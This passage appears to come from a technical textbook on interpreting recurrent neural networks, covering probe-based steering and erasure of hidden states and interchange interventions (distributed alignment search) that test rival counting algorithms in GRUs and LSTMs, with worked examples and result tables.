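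The unit ablations in the agreement model changed the hidden state one unit at a time. A linear classifier's weight vector gives a direction across all the units, and the researcher can move the whole state along it.

### Moving the state down the gradient

Giulianelli and colleagues tried this on the English LSTM language model in 2018. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits them with the first demonstration that a trained probe can steer a model's behaviour. They trained four classifiers to predict the verb's number, one for the hidden state and one for the cell state of each layer, on sentences with the same layout as in their temporal generalization matrices. They then processed each test sentence as follows:

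1. Run the LSTM up to and including the subject, then stop.
2. Apply the classifiers and compare their predictions with the correct number.
3. Compute the gradient of each classifier's error with respect to the state, and move the state a small step against it.
4. Let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence from the altered state.

All the weights stay fixed, both in the LSTM and in the classifiers. For a logistic classifier with $y = 1$ for plural and $y = 0$ for singular, write $z = w \cdot h + a$ and $p = \sigma(z)$. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $z$ is $p - y$, and the derivative of $z$ with respect to $h$ is $w$. The gradient is therefore $(p - y)\,w$, and a step of size $\eta$ against it gives

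$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

$$z' = z + \eta\,(y - p)\,\lVert w \rVert^2$$

Giulianelli and colleagues chose $\eta = 0.5$ by trial. In a made-up example with two hidden units, the subject is plural, the state is $h = (-0.2, 0.4)$, and the classifier has $w = (2, -1)$ and $a = 0$. Then $z = -0.8$ and $p = 0.31$, so the classifier wrongly predicts a singular subject. The step adds $0.5 \times 0.69 \times (2, -1) = (0.69, -0.345)$, which gives $h' = (0.49, 0.055)$, $z' = 0.925$ and $p' = 0.72$. For a plural subject that the classifier already classifies correctly, with $h = (0.8, -0.6)$ and $p = 0.90$, the step is only $(0.10, -0.05)$ and $p$ rises to 0.92.

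The intervention mostly corrects states that the classifier misreads and leaves the others almost unchanged. (With a squared error instead of cross-entropy, the step would also contain the factor $p(1-p)$, and a state that the classifier misreads with great confidence would hardly move.) The change is always parallel to $w$, so whatever the state encodes in perpendicular directions stays the same. The size of the change also depends on the length of $w$, and therefore on the penalty used in fitting the classifier.

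### Three more sentences, and eighteen

These are the percentages of sentences for which the language model preferred the correct verb:

| Sentences | Without intervention | With intervention | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 78.1 | 85.4 | 3 of 41 |
| Nonsense | 70.7 | 75.6 | 18 of 369 |

The last column follows from the sizes of the two sets. Giulianelli and colleagues describe the effect as very large, but a difference of three sentences is weak evidence, because a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25 even if no sentence changed for the worse. Most of the evidence comes from the nonsense sentences, although these are nine variants of each original, so they are not 369 independent tests.

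Most errors also remained. The model still got 6 of the original sentences and 90 of the nonsense ones wrong, even though the classifiers had received the correct grammatical number. The step may have been too small, or an attractor may have overwritten the correction later.

After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the unaltered model gave the incorrect "suggest" a slightly higher log probability (−5.70) than the correct "suggests" (−5.75). With the intervention, "suggests" rose only to −5.69, while "suggest" fell to −6.44, which roughly halved its probability. The words between the subject and the verb were about as predictable as before. On a small corpus, Giulianelli and colleagues found no strong difference in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each next word.

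Classifiers applied at later steps also predicted the number more accurately than without the intervention, and for some components the improvement grew as the sentence went on. A lasting improvement is not surprising in the cell state, since a forget gate near 1 preserves any change, useful or not. The improvement in the gates is more informative because the intervention did not change them directly. The LSTM's own weights must have turned the altered state into gate values from which a separate classifier could predict the correct number.

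### What a successful push establishes

Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that their classifiers pick up features that the LSTM actually uses. But their intervention uses the correct label to change the hidden state on every test sentence, so any change that carries this information to the verb predictions will raise accuracy. Adding a constant to the correct verb's score in the output layer would also raise accuracy, without showing how the LSTM keeps track of number.

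The gain shows that pushing the state along $w$ can change the output, but the network may normally rely on a different direction. If later computations respond to the state along some unit vector $u$, a push of length $s$ along $w$ moves the state along $u$ by $s$ times the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $u$. With a cosine of 0.3, most of the push is orthogonal to $u$, but it can still flip a close decision.

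*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) notes two further concerns about gradient interventions: they may change the target property incompletely, or change other properties along with it. The perplexity check addresses the second concern only roughly. In an LSTM, there is also the problem that the hidden state normally equals $o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$, and changing the hidden and cell states separately will usually break this relation. The LSTM then continues from a state it could not have reached by itself.

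Several controls would strengthen the inference, but Giulianelli and colleagues report none of them. The simplest is to move the hidden state the same distance in a random direction. In a layer of 650 units, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given $u$, so this change should have little effect. Because states vary very little in many directions, Jiang also used random directions along which the states varied about as much as they did along the probe's direction.

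Pushing the hidden state towards the wrong number would be just as useful. The model got 32 of the 41 original sentences right, so accuracy has far more room to fall than to rise. If the direction encodes number, this push should cause agreement errors, and pushing every sentence towards the plural should make the model favour plural verbs whatever the subject.

For a numerical variable, one can predict the size of the effect as well. The smallest change to the state that raises a linear regressor's prediction by $\Delta$ is

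$$h' = h + \Delta\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

In ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), the running total after the 3 is 6 and the final answer is −1. If the arithmetic GRU follows the cumulative strategy, raising the decoded total from 6 to 9 should raise the answer by 3, to 2. If it follows the recursive strategy, raising the decoded result of the inner bracket from −1 to 2 should lower the answer by 3, to −4, because that bracket is part of what the expression subtracts from 5. A change to the hidden state that only disrupted the network would be unlikely to shift the answer in the right direction by the right amount.

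### Erasing the direction

To test whether a network needs a variable, the researcher removes it. With $\hat{w} = w / \lVert w \rVert$, the usual operation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Removing the hidden state's component along the classifier's weight vector $w$ leaves a new state $h'$. Because $w \cdot h'$ is 0 for every sentence, the classifier always gives the same answer. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applies this kind of erasure and measures the model's behaviour.

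Removing one direction is usually not enough to erase a variable from the hidden state, as Jiang shows with an example. Suppose a state holds the same variable twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the classifier reads only the first entry. Erasing the classifier's direction leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new classifier can recover $y$ perfectly. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first entry, even though $y$ is still in the state, and doesn't change if it uses the second, so neither outcome shows whether the network needs $y$.

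Jiang found this redundancy in trained networks of five kinds, including LSTMs and GRUs. After the removal of one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. Jiang therefore kept fitting and removing directions until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. The table gives results for networks that track whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones. The losses are shares of the accuracy above chance:

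| Network | Refitted probe after erasure (chance 0.5) | Loss from erasure | Loss from as many random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |

Removing a single direction had reduced performance on this task by at most 4.9 per cent, which would have suggested that the networks hardly used the variable. The larger erasure suggests the opposite. But the LSTM's refitted probe still scored 0.859, so the variable was partly readable even after the LSTM had lost nearly all its accuracy. By Jiang's own reasoning, this result shows that the LSTM needs the removed directions but does not show that it needs the variable.

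In one Mamba network, removing 23 directions from a layer reduced the probe's accuracy to chance but did not reduce the network's accuracy. The variable had been decodable from that layer, but the network did not need it there, at least in linear form.

Erasing many directions can harm a model for reasons unrelated to the variable. On bracket strings, removing 100 random directions reduced the above-chance accuracy of Jiang's LSTM by 63 per cent. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares three methods of erasure. In two of three cases, random projections hurt the main task more than one of these methods, iterative nullspace projection, did. This did not happen with the other two methods, which are more precise. One of them, LEACE, makes the smallest change that leaves no linear classifier better than a constant guess, so it is a sensible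 first choice for the agreement model. If the LSTM depends on the subject's number, erasing that number from both layers after the subject should reduce agreement accuracy to chance, or below chance where the short-range units pick up an attractor.

### Steering a network that plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban-playing agent with three convolutional LSTM layers, whose cell state has 32 numbers for every square of the grid. They trained linear probes on the cell state to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either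 answer could be "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the picture of the board.

Each answer $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$, and Bush and colleagues steered the agent by adding that vector to the cell state $g$ at a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or box had moved there. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar length from untrained probes. The table shows success rates in per cent:

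| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is better evidence than the agreement experiment, because the agent moved towards a worse choice than its own and because random vectors had less effect. The push also specified only the first square of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. Still, the random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates for the agent's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, so some of them must have worked well. Perhaps almost any strange value on the short route makes the agent avoid it. When Bush and colleagues did not change the short route's values, success fell, especially for the agent's own route.

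Weak vectors had little effect and strong ones disrupted the agent, but vectors of a suitable strength could help it. The agent always failed one set of 200 levels because its first move blocked a corridor. Adding part of a good plan to its hidden state let it solve some of them.

Good decoding did not guarantee good steering. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, intervened on a network of the same design in harder levels. They compared each probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with how often an intervention changed the agent's action as intended:

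| Decoded variable | F1 score | Intended change, per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 |

The box figure rises to 82.5 per cent if any of the three other directions counts as a success, as long as the push doesn't lead straight into a dead end. Once the interventions stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

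*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), helps explain why the box probe steers so well. It found that the network stores its plan in individual channels of the hidden state, many of them tied to one direction of movement. The probes had simply combined these channels. Clearing the stored values of 59 such channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for 37 other channels. The agent's movement channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, which would explain part of the agent probe's low score.

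### Directions that a network can lose

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found the opposite pattern in another recurrent network. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has a high-level state and a low-level state that it updates more often, and it improves its answer to a puzzle over up to 16 rounds. Linear probes on the high-level state predicted with 88.3 per cent accuracy whether a Sudoku digit clashed with another in its row, and with 95.7 per cent accuracy whether a proposed path through a maze was valid. But when Rodrigues and Kang projected out the probes' directions, performance changed very little, and no more than when they removed random directions.

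Setting the high-level state to zero in every round lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points, so the states themselves matter. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the model's computation is spread across its states and that the probe directions have no special causal role.

Some of the probes are about as accurate as a constant answer would be. The model fills in about 82 per cent of Sudoku cells correctly, so always answering "correct" would match the probe for correctness, which scored 82.5 per cent. About 93 per cent of the model's final maze paths are valid, so always answering "valid" would also come close to the accuracy of the probe for valid paths. Erasing a direction that carries so little information could hardly have much effect. Other variables are certainly present, though, since a probe with ten possible answers identified the digit in a cell 98.9 per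 cent of the time.

### Why steering worked and erasure did not

Bush and colleagues added a vector, which tests whether a direction can control behaviour, while Rodrigues and Kang removed one, which tests whether the network can still perform the task without it. Both results can occur in the same network, as Jiang's example of a variable stored twice shows. Adding to the entry that the network uses changes the output, but erasing the other entry does not. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, and their different results alone are not evidence that the two networks work differently.

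A single direction also has more influence in some networks than in others. The Sokoban agent has only 32 numbers per square in each layer, and in the network of the same design that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, the plan occupies 59 of the 96 channels. Each position in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 512 numbers in each state, so removing a random direction takes away on average only 0.2 per cent of the state's squared length. A state this large has room for several copies of the same information, and Rodrigues and Kang's refits suggest that such copies exist. When they retrained the Sudoku probes from different starting points, the directions for the same variable had an average cosine of only about 0.71. For dead ends in the maze, the average cosine was 0.02 in the high-level state, although those probes were 83.5 per cent accurate.

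A recurrent network can also restore information that a researcher erases. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model receives the puzzle again at every low-level update, so it can recompute any variable that depends on the puzzle alone, whereas the agreement LSTM receives the subject only once. Later computation can rebuild a variable even without new input. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), erasing the direction that marked memorised text in one layer of a small language model cut the probe's signal from 0.643 to 0.161, but the signal partly recovered two layers later and the model continued to reproduce the text.

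Finally, the variables play different roles. The direction a box will move is a decision the agent has to carry out, while a clash in a Sudoku row is a fact about the current answer. A probe might infer the clash from the digits in the state even if the model never checks for clashes. The Sokoban results show that a variable's role can matter a lot even within one network, since the next box was easier to decode than the agent's direction and neither steered the agent well.

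Running the missing half of each experiment would separate these explanations. In the Sokoban agent, one could erase the probes' plan directions, refit the probes to check that the plan is gone, and compare the damage with that from erasing random directions. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, one could add the clash vector to the hidden state of a cell whose digit is correct. If the model uses this variable to find its mistakes, it should change that digit more often than when a random vector of the same length is added.

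## Swapping variables between runs to test rival algorithms

An interchange intervention changes a network's hidden state using a value the network has produced, whereas researchers who push the state along a classifier's direction choose the size of the push. The researcher runs the network on a source input and a target input, replaces part of the target run's state with the same part of the source run's state, and lets the target run continue. Making the same replacement among the variables of a hypothesised program gives an exact prediction of the new output. The operation is also called activation patching (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*).

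### Two programs for counting

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used such swaps to find out how GRUs and LSTMs count. Each sequence begins with 1 to 20 demonstration symbols (D), followed by a trigger (T). The network must then produce equally many response symbols (R) and an end marker. Two programs solve the task:

- The up-down program has one count. It adds 1 for every D, subtracts 1 for every R and stops at 0.
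- The up-up program counts the D's and the R's separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

Both also store the phase, that is, whether the trigger has appeared. They always give the same answers, so the network's ordinary outputs can't distinguish them, but swaps can. Suppose the source run has read D D D and the target run has read D T R, so that the target run is about to stop:

| Variable taken from the source | Value in source | Value in target | Further R's after the swap |
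| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0 |
| Single count (up-down) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Count of D's (up-up) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Count of R's (up-up) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Finding the part to swap

A network rarely keeps a variable in units of its own. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others developed, therefore learns a rotation of the state that puts the variable into separate coordinates. The swap is

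$$h' = Q^{-1}\bigl((I - M)\,Q\,h^{\text{target}} + M\,Q\,h^{\text{source}}\bigr)$$

where $Q$ is the rotation matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $M$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every coordinate to swap and a 0 elsewhere. The formula rotates both states, takes the marked coordinates from the source and the rest from the target, and rotates the result back.

The program computes the correct continuation after the swap for thousands of pairs of runs. Gradient descent then adjusts $Q$ until the network's outputs match these continuations, while the network's weights stay frozen. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct continuations on new pairs.

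Here is a made-up LSTM with two cells. The rotation is

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the rotated coordinates are the up-down count and the phase (−1 before the trigger, 1 after it):

| State | Cells | Count, phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source, after D D D | (1.41, 2.83) | (3, −1) |
| Target, after D T R | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1) |
| Target with the source's count | (2.83, 1.41) | (3, 1) |
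| Target with the source's first cell | (1.41, −0.71) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Target with the source's second cell | (0.71, 2.83) | (2.5, −1.5) |

Swapping the count coordinate does not change the phase, so the network should produce three more R's. Swapping either cell changes both variables and transfers neither correctly.

The swap has to be partial because replacing a GRU's entire state would make it continue exactly like the source run, whatever algorithm it followed. The state is the GRU's only record of earlier inputs. By contrast, when Grant and colleagues replaced the entire latest first-layer state in two-layer transformers, the networks still produced their original output in 96.4 per cent of cases, because they recompute the number from the earlier symbols at every step.

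### Results for GRUs and LSTMs

The task had three versions. The multi-object version used three kinds of D, the single-object version used one, and the same-object version used one symbol for both D and R. For each version, Grant and colleagues trained five GRUs and five LSTMs with 128 units, leaving the numbers 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training. All the networks they analysed were more than 99 per cent accurate. For the LSTMs, they joined the hidden state and the cell state into one vector.

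They fitted a separate rotation for each variable on 10,000 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others. A swap counted as correct only if the network got every later R and the end marker right. They swapped either 16 or 64 coordinates and kept the better result. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Variable | Multi-object | Single-object | Same-object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | Single count | 94.6 | 90.8 | 37.0 |
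| GRU | Phase | 93.7 | 88.9 | 37.3 |
| GRU | Count of D's | 48.1 | 60.6 | 25.0 |
| GRU | Count of R's | 41.7 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| LSTM | Single count | 99.3 | 98.9 | 95.8 |
| LSTM | Phase | 99.1 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| LSTM | Count of D's | 54.2 | 40.9 | 86.0 |
| LSTM | Count of R's | 53.7 | 43.9 | 80.1 |

When D and R are different symbols, the up-down program fits both kinds of network clearly better than the up-up program. If both runs are still reading D's, swapping the count of D's has the same effect as swapping the single count, so a network with one counter passes those swaps under either program. The up-up scores of around 50 per cent therefore don't mean that the networks half follow that program.

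Scores for different variables also have different baselines. With this way of sampling positions, making no swap would still give the correct output in about 8 per cent of the single-count tests, where the two counts match, and in about half of the phase tests. The same-object GRUs scored 37.3 per cent on the phase tests, which is below that baseline, so the swap must have damaged other information.

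Plots suggest that the states of same-object GRUs move differently from the trigger onwards. In a multi-object GRU, the states move along a line while it reads the D's, jump sideways at the trigger and come back along a parallel line. In a same-object GRU, they jump to the start of the parallel line and keep moving in the same direction, at a speed that depends on the number of D's. Grant and colleagues wrote a third program to match this same-object pattern. It always covers a distance of 20 after the trigger, so five D's lead to five steps of 4. With a rotation, the program reached only 58.1 per cent.

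Even in the multi-object GRUs, the count behaves more like a quantity than like an integer in a computer program. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. The networks and the rotations were both trained more often on small counts, which may partly explain this pattern.

### Two units that looked like counters

In a smaller LSTM with 20 units, two units visibly rose and fell with the count. Plots of such units were the main evidence for counters in several earlier studies of bracket languages. But when Grant and colleagues swapped the values of both units between runs, the count transferred in only 39.9 per cent of cases, and the errors followed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one.

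A learned linear map (described below) did transfer the count in 82.6 per cent of cases by swapping a single direction across all 20 units. The two units carried part of the variable, and the rest of the network presumably still held the old count.

### When both programs fit

To understand the same-object GRUs, Grant and colleagues replaced the rotation with a general invertible linear map, $z = X(h + b)$. A rotation keeps all its coordinate axes perpendicular, whereas the directions in a linear map can meet at any angle. These are the accuracies in per cent:

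| Network | Variable | Multi-object | Single-object | Same-object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | Single count | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| GRU | Phase | 98.8 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| GRU | Count of D's | 91.7 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
| GRU | Count of R's | 92.2 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | Single count | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| LSTM | Phase | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| LSTM | Count of D's | 98.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| LSTM | Count of R's | 98.6 | 99.1 | 97.0 |

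In the same-object GRUs, both programs now fit above 95 per cent. The likely reason is that the single count is the difference of the other two. Suppose the state stores the number of D's, $d$, along a direction $a$ and the number of R's, $r$, along a direction $b$. The same vector can then be written in two ways:

$$d\,a + r\,b = (d - r)\,a + r\,(a + b)$$

The left side describes the up-up program, and the right side contains the single count $d - r$. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, $a$ and $a + b$ are not. A rotation therefore can't use both pairs of directions, but a linear map can.

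The high up-up scores show that the networks retain some trace of the original number of D's, although the up-down program doesn't need it. After D D T R and after D D D T R R, that program is in the same state, with a count of 1 in the response phase. If a network stored only the count and the phase, no map could recover the different numbers of D's from it.

Grant and colleagues conclude that one can recover a count and a phase from the same-object GRUs with a linear map and use them to control the output, but not that the networks have these as separate variables. As evidence that a linear map can't make every program fit, they report that their third program reached 72.2 per cent on a multi-object GRU and 89.4 per cent on a same-object one. The second figure is a weak negative control because they had modelled the program on that network.

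Swapping fewer coordinates can restore some of the contrast. With a linear map and only one swapped coordinate, the multi-object GRUs scored 94.4 per cent for the single count and 75.8 per cent for the count of D's, but the LSTMs' scores were still nearly equal, at 92.4 and 91.2 per cent.

### Storage by scale

Rotations can also be too restrictive, as they were for the small sequence-repeating GRUs of Csordás and colleagues. The researchers used a variant of DAS to test their first two hypotheses, in which each position or each pair of symbols has its own directions. For the third, in which positions differ only in scale, they changed the symbol at position $j$ with

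$$h' = h + s_j \circ (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

where the $e$'s are learned vectors for the new and old symbols, and $s_j$ is a learned scale that depends mainly on an exponential function of $j$. The table gives the percentage of interventions after which the GRU produced the intended sequence:

| Units | Directions per position | Directions per pair | Shared directions, different scales |
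| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

To check whether DAS simply works badly on small networks, Csordás and colleagues applied it to equally small GRUs that did not receive their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence. DAS succeeded on those, so small size alone does not explain its failure to find directions in the original small GRUs. When the researchers fixed the parameters that control how the scale depends on position, instead of learning them, accuracy at 64 units dropped from 87 to 21 per cent.

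The third intervention is not especially flexible either. With 30 symbols and 64 units, it has 2,176 learned numbers, while a rotation of 64 units has 2,016 free parameters. But it also worked on the largest GRUs, where separate directions worked at least as well. Csordás and colleagues suspect it worked there because the gates close in order of position in all the networks, so scaling can imitate separate directions. A successful intervention on the large GRUs therefore doesn't show which of the two schemes they use.

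### What an unrestricted map can do

If some codes are not linear, the obvious next step is to allow any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test nearly empty. For any network and any program, some map gives perfect interchange accuracy under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings are.
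2. Different inputs always lead to different states, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the program's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, a state that identifies the input contains everything needed to compute any program's variables. An unrestricted map can compute those variables itself and then return a state that leads to the required output. Classifiers with hidden layers raise the same problem because they can also compute the variables themselves.

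A recurrent network that stored only a count and a phase would violate the second assumption, because many inputs would lead to the same state. But in real networks, different inputs rarely produce exactly the same hidden state, and a flexible map can exploit small differences.

Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps. They tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the model with 410 million parameters, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, including before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

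Rotations passed a similar check in the counting experiment. The multi-object GRUs' accuracy on count swaps started near 0 and rose only when the networks began to solve the task. Such a curve is a useful untrained baseline for any map, and it is more important for more flexible maps.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and they accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every program that some map can align with it. But they deny that every such alignment explains the network, because a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, if a child succeeds at a task by judging whether two shapes or two faces are the same, the child should also succeed with arrows. A map that computes the variables itself gives no reason to expect the network to generalise in this way.

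Sutter and colleagues largely agree about the importance of generalisation. When they tested a map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. A comparable test for the counting networks would fit the map on numbers up to 10 and try swaps with 11 to 20. This could expose a map that had memorised particular cases. It probably would not distinguish the up-down and up-up programs under a linear map, because the single count is the difference between the other two for every number.

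### States that the network never reaches

Although each swapped value comes from a real run, swapping can produce a combination that never occurs in one. In the example with D D D and D T R, the target run after the swap has three responses still to produce after a single D, which never happens in an ordinary sequence. If the network also keeps a trace of the original number, the new state contains two conflicting numbers.

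Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily swaps can produce states outside the natural range. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. For almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes, enough swaps will produce such a state. They also tested DAS and two other methods in real models, and in each case the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other.

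The difference between altered and natural states is harmless if it does not affect the later layers. It is a problem if the unnatural state activates a normally inactive part of the network that happens to produce the expected output, because the researcher would then credit the wrong mechanism. Grant, Han and colleagues propose an additional loss that keeps altered states closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this loss reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. They present it as a first step because it reduces all divergence without identifying which part is harmful.

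### Keeping some dimensions and randomising the rest

Researchers can also transfer a hidden state between runs to learn which of its dimensions matter when they have no program to test. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained a GRU agent to find its way through small mazes while seeing only the nine squares around it. The agent returned to the start after each attempt but kept its hidden state, so it could remember the maze. After a few attempts, the agent settled into a fixed route and its hidden state settled into a closed loop.

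To find the dimensions that encode the route, they used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds weighted sums of the hidden units and weighted sums of a description of the route that correlate as strongly as possible. They then took the state of an agent that had settled on a good route, altered some of its dimensions and gave it to an agent at the start of an episode. The table shows the most common number of steps before the agent settled:

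| Initial hidden state | Steps, approximately |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary start without memory | 250 |
| Full state from the settled agent | 50 |
| Best-correlated dimensions kept, all others random | 50 |
| Best-correlated dimensions random, all others kept | 250 |

The selected dimensions were both sufficient and necessary for the benefit, so this combines the two tests that the work on Sokoban and Sudoku had left separate. General disruption can't explain the last row, because randomising all the other dimensions did no harm.

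But the experiment only locates information and doesn't test an algorithm. The selected dimensions could hold a map of the maze, a list of moves or only the direction of the goal, and any of these would let the agent skip its search. Swapping states between two mazes would be a more specific test. If the state encodes a list of moves, an agent given the state from another maze should try to repeat that maze's route even where walls block it.

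### Compared with decoding

Swapping tests whether the network uses a variable, which decoding alone can't show. A classifier could decode the count from the two units in the small LSTM because they correlate with it, but swapping their values usually didn't change the count on which the network acted. The training signals also differ, since a diagnostic classifier learns from the values of the hypothesised variable and DAS learns from the output that the program predicts. DAS therefore doesn't require the state to represent those values on any particular numerical scale.

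However, both methods fit a map and then interpret its success, so they share several weaknesses. A flexible map can itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, and a test for one variable can succeed because the network represents a related one. A failure may only mean that the map had the wrong form, as it did for the small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues. Both methods can also test only those programs that someone has already proposed.

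The arithmetic GRU would be a good subject for such swaps. The target could be ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ) and the source ( 1 + ( ( 4 − 1 ) + 7 ) ), with both runs stopped just before the first closing bracket. The running totals are then 6 and 4, and the inner brackets' results are −1 and 3. The target's answer is normally −1. If the network follows the cumulative strategy, swapping the running total should change it to −3. If it follows the recursive strategy, swapping the inner result should change it to −5. Moving the whole state would give 11, the source's answer.

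A rotation of 15 units has only 105 free parameters, so it would be unlikely to produce a variable that the network doesn't compute. The pairs should still include many subtracted brackets, because with only added brackets a general linear map could make both strategies fit, as it did for the counters.
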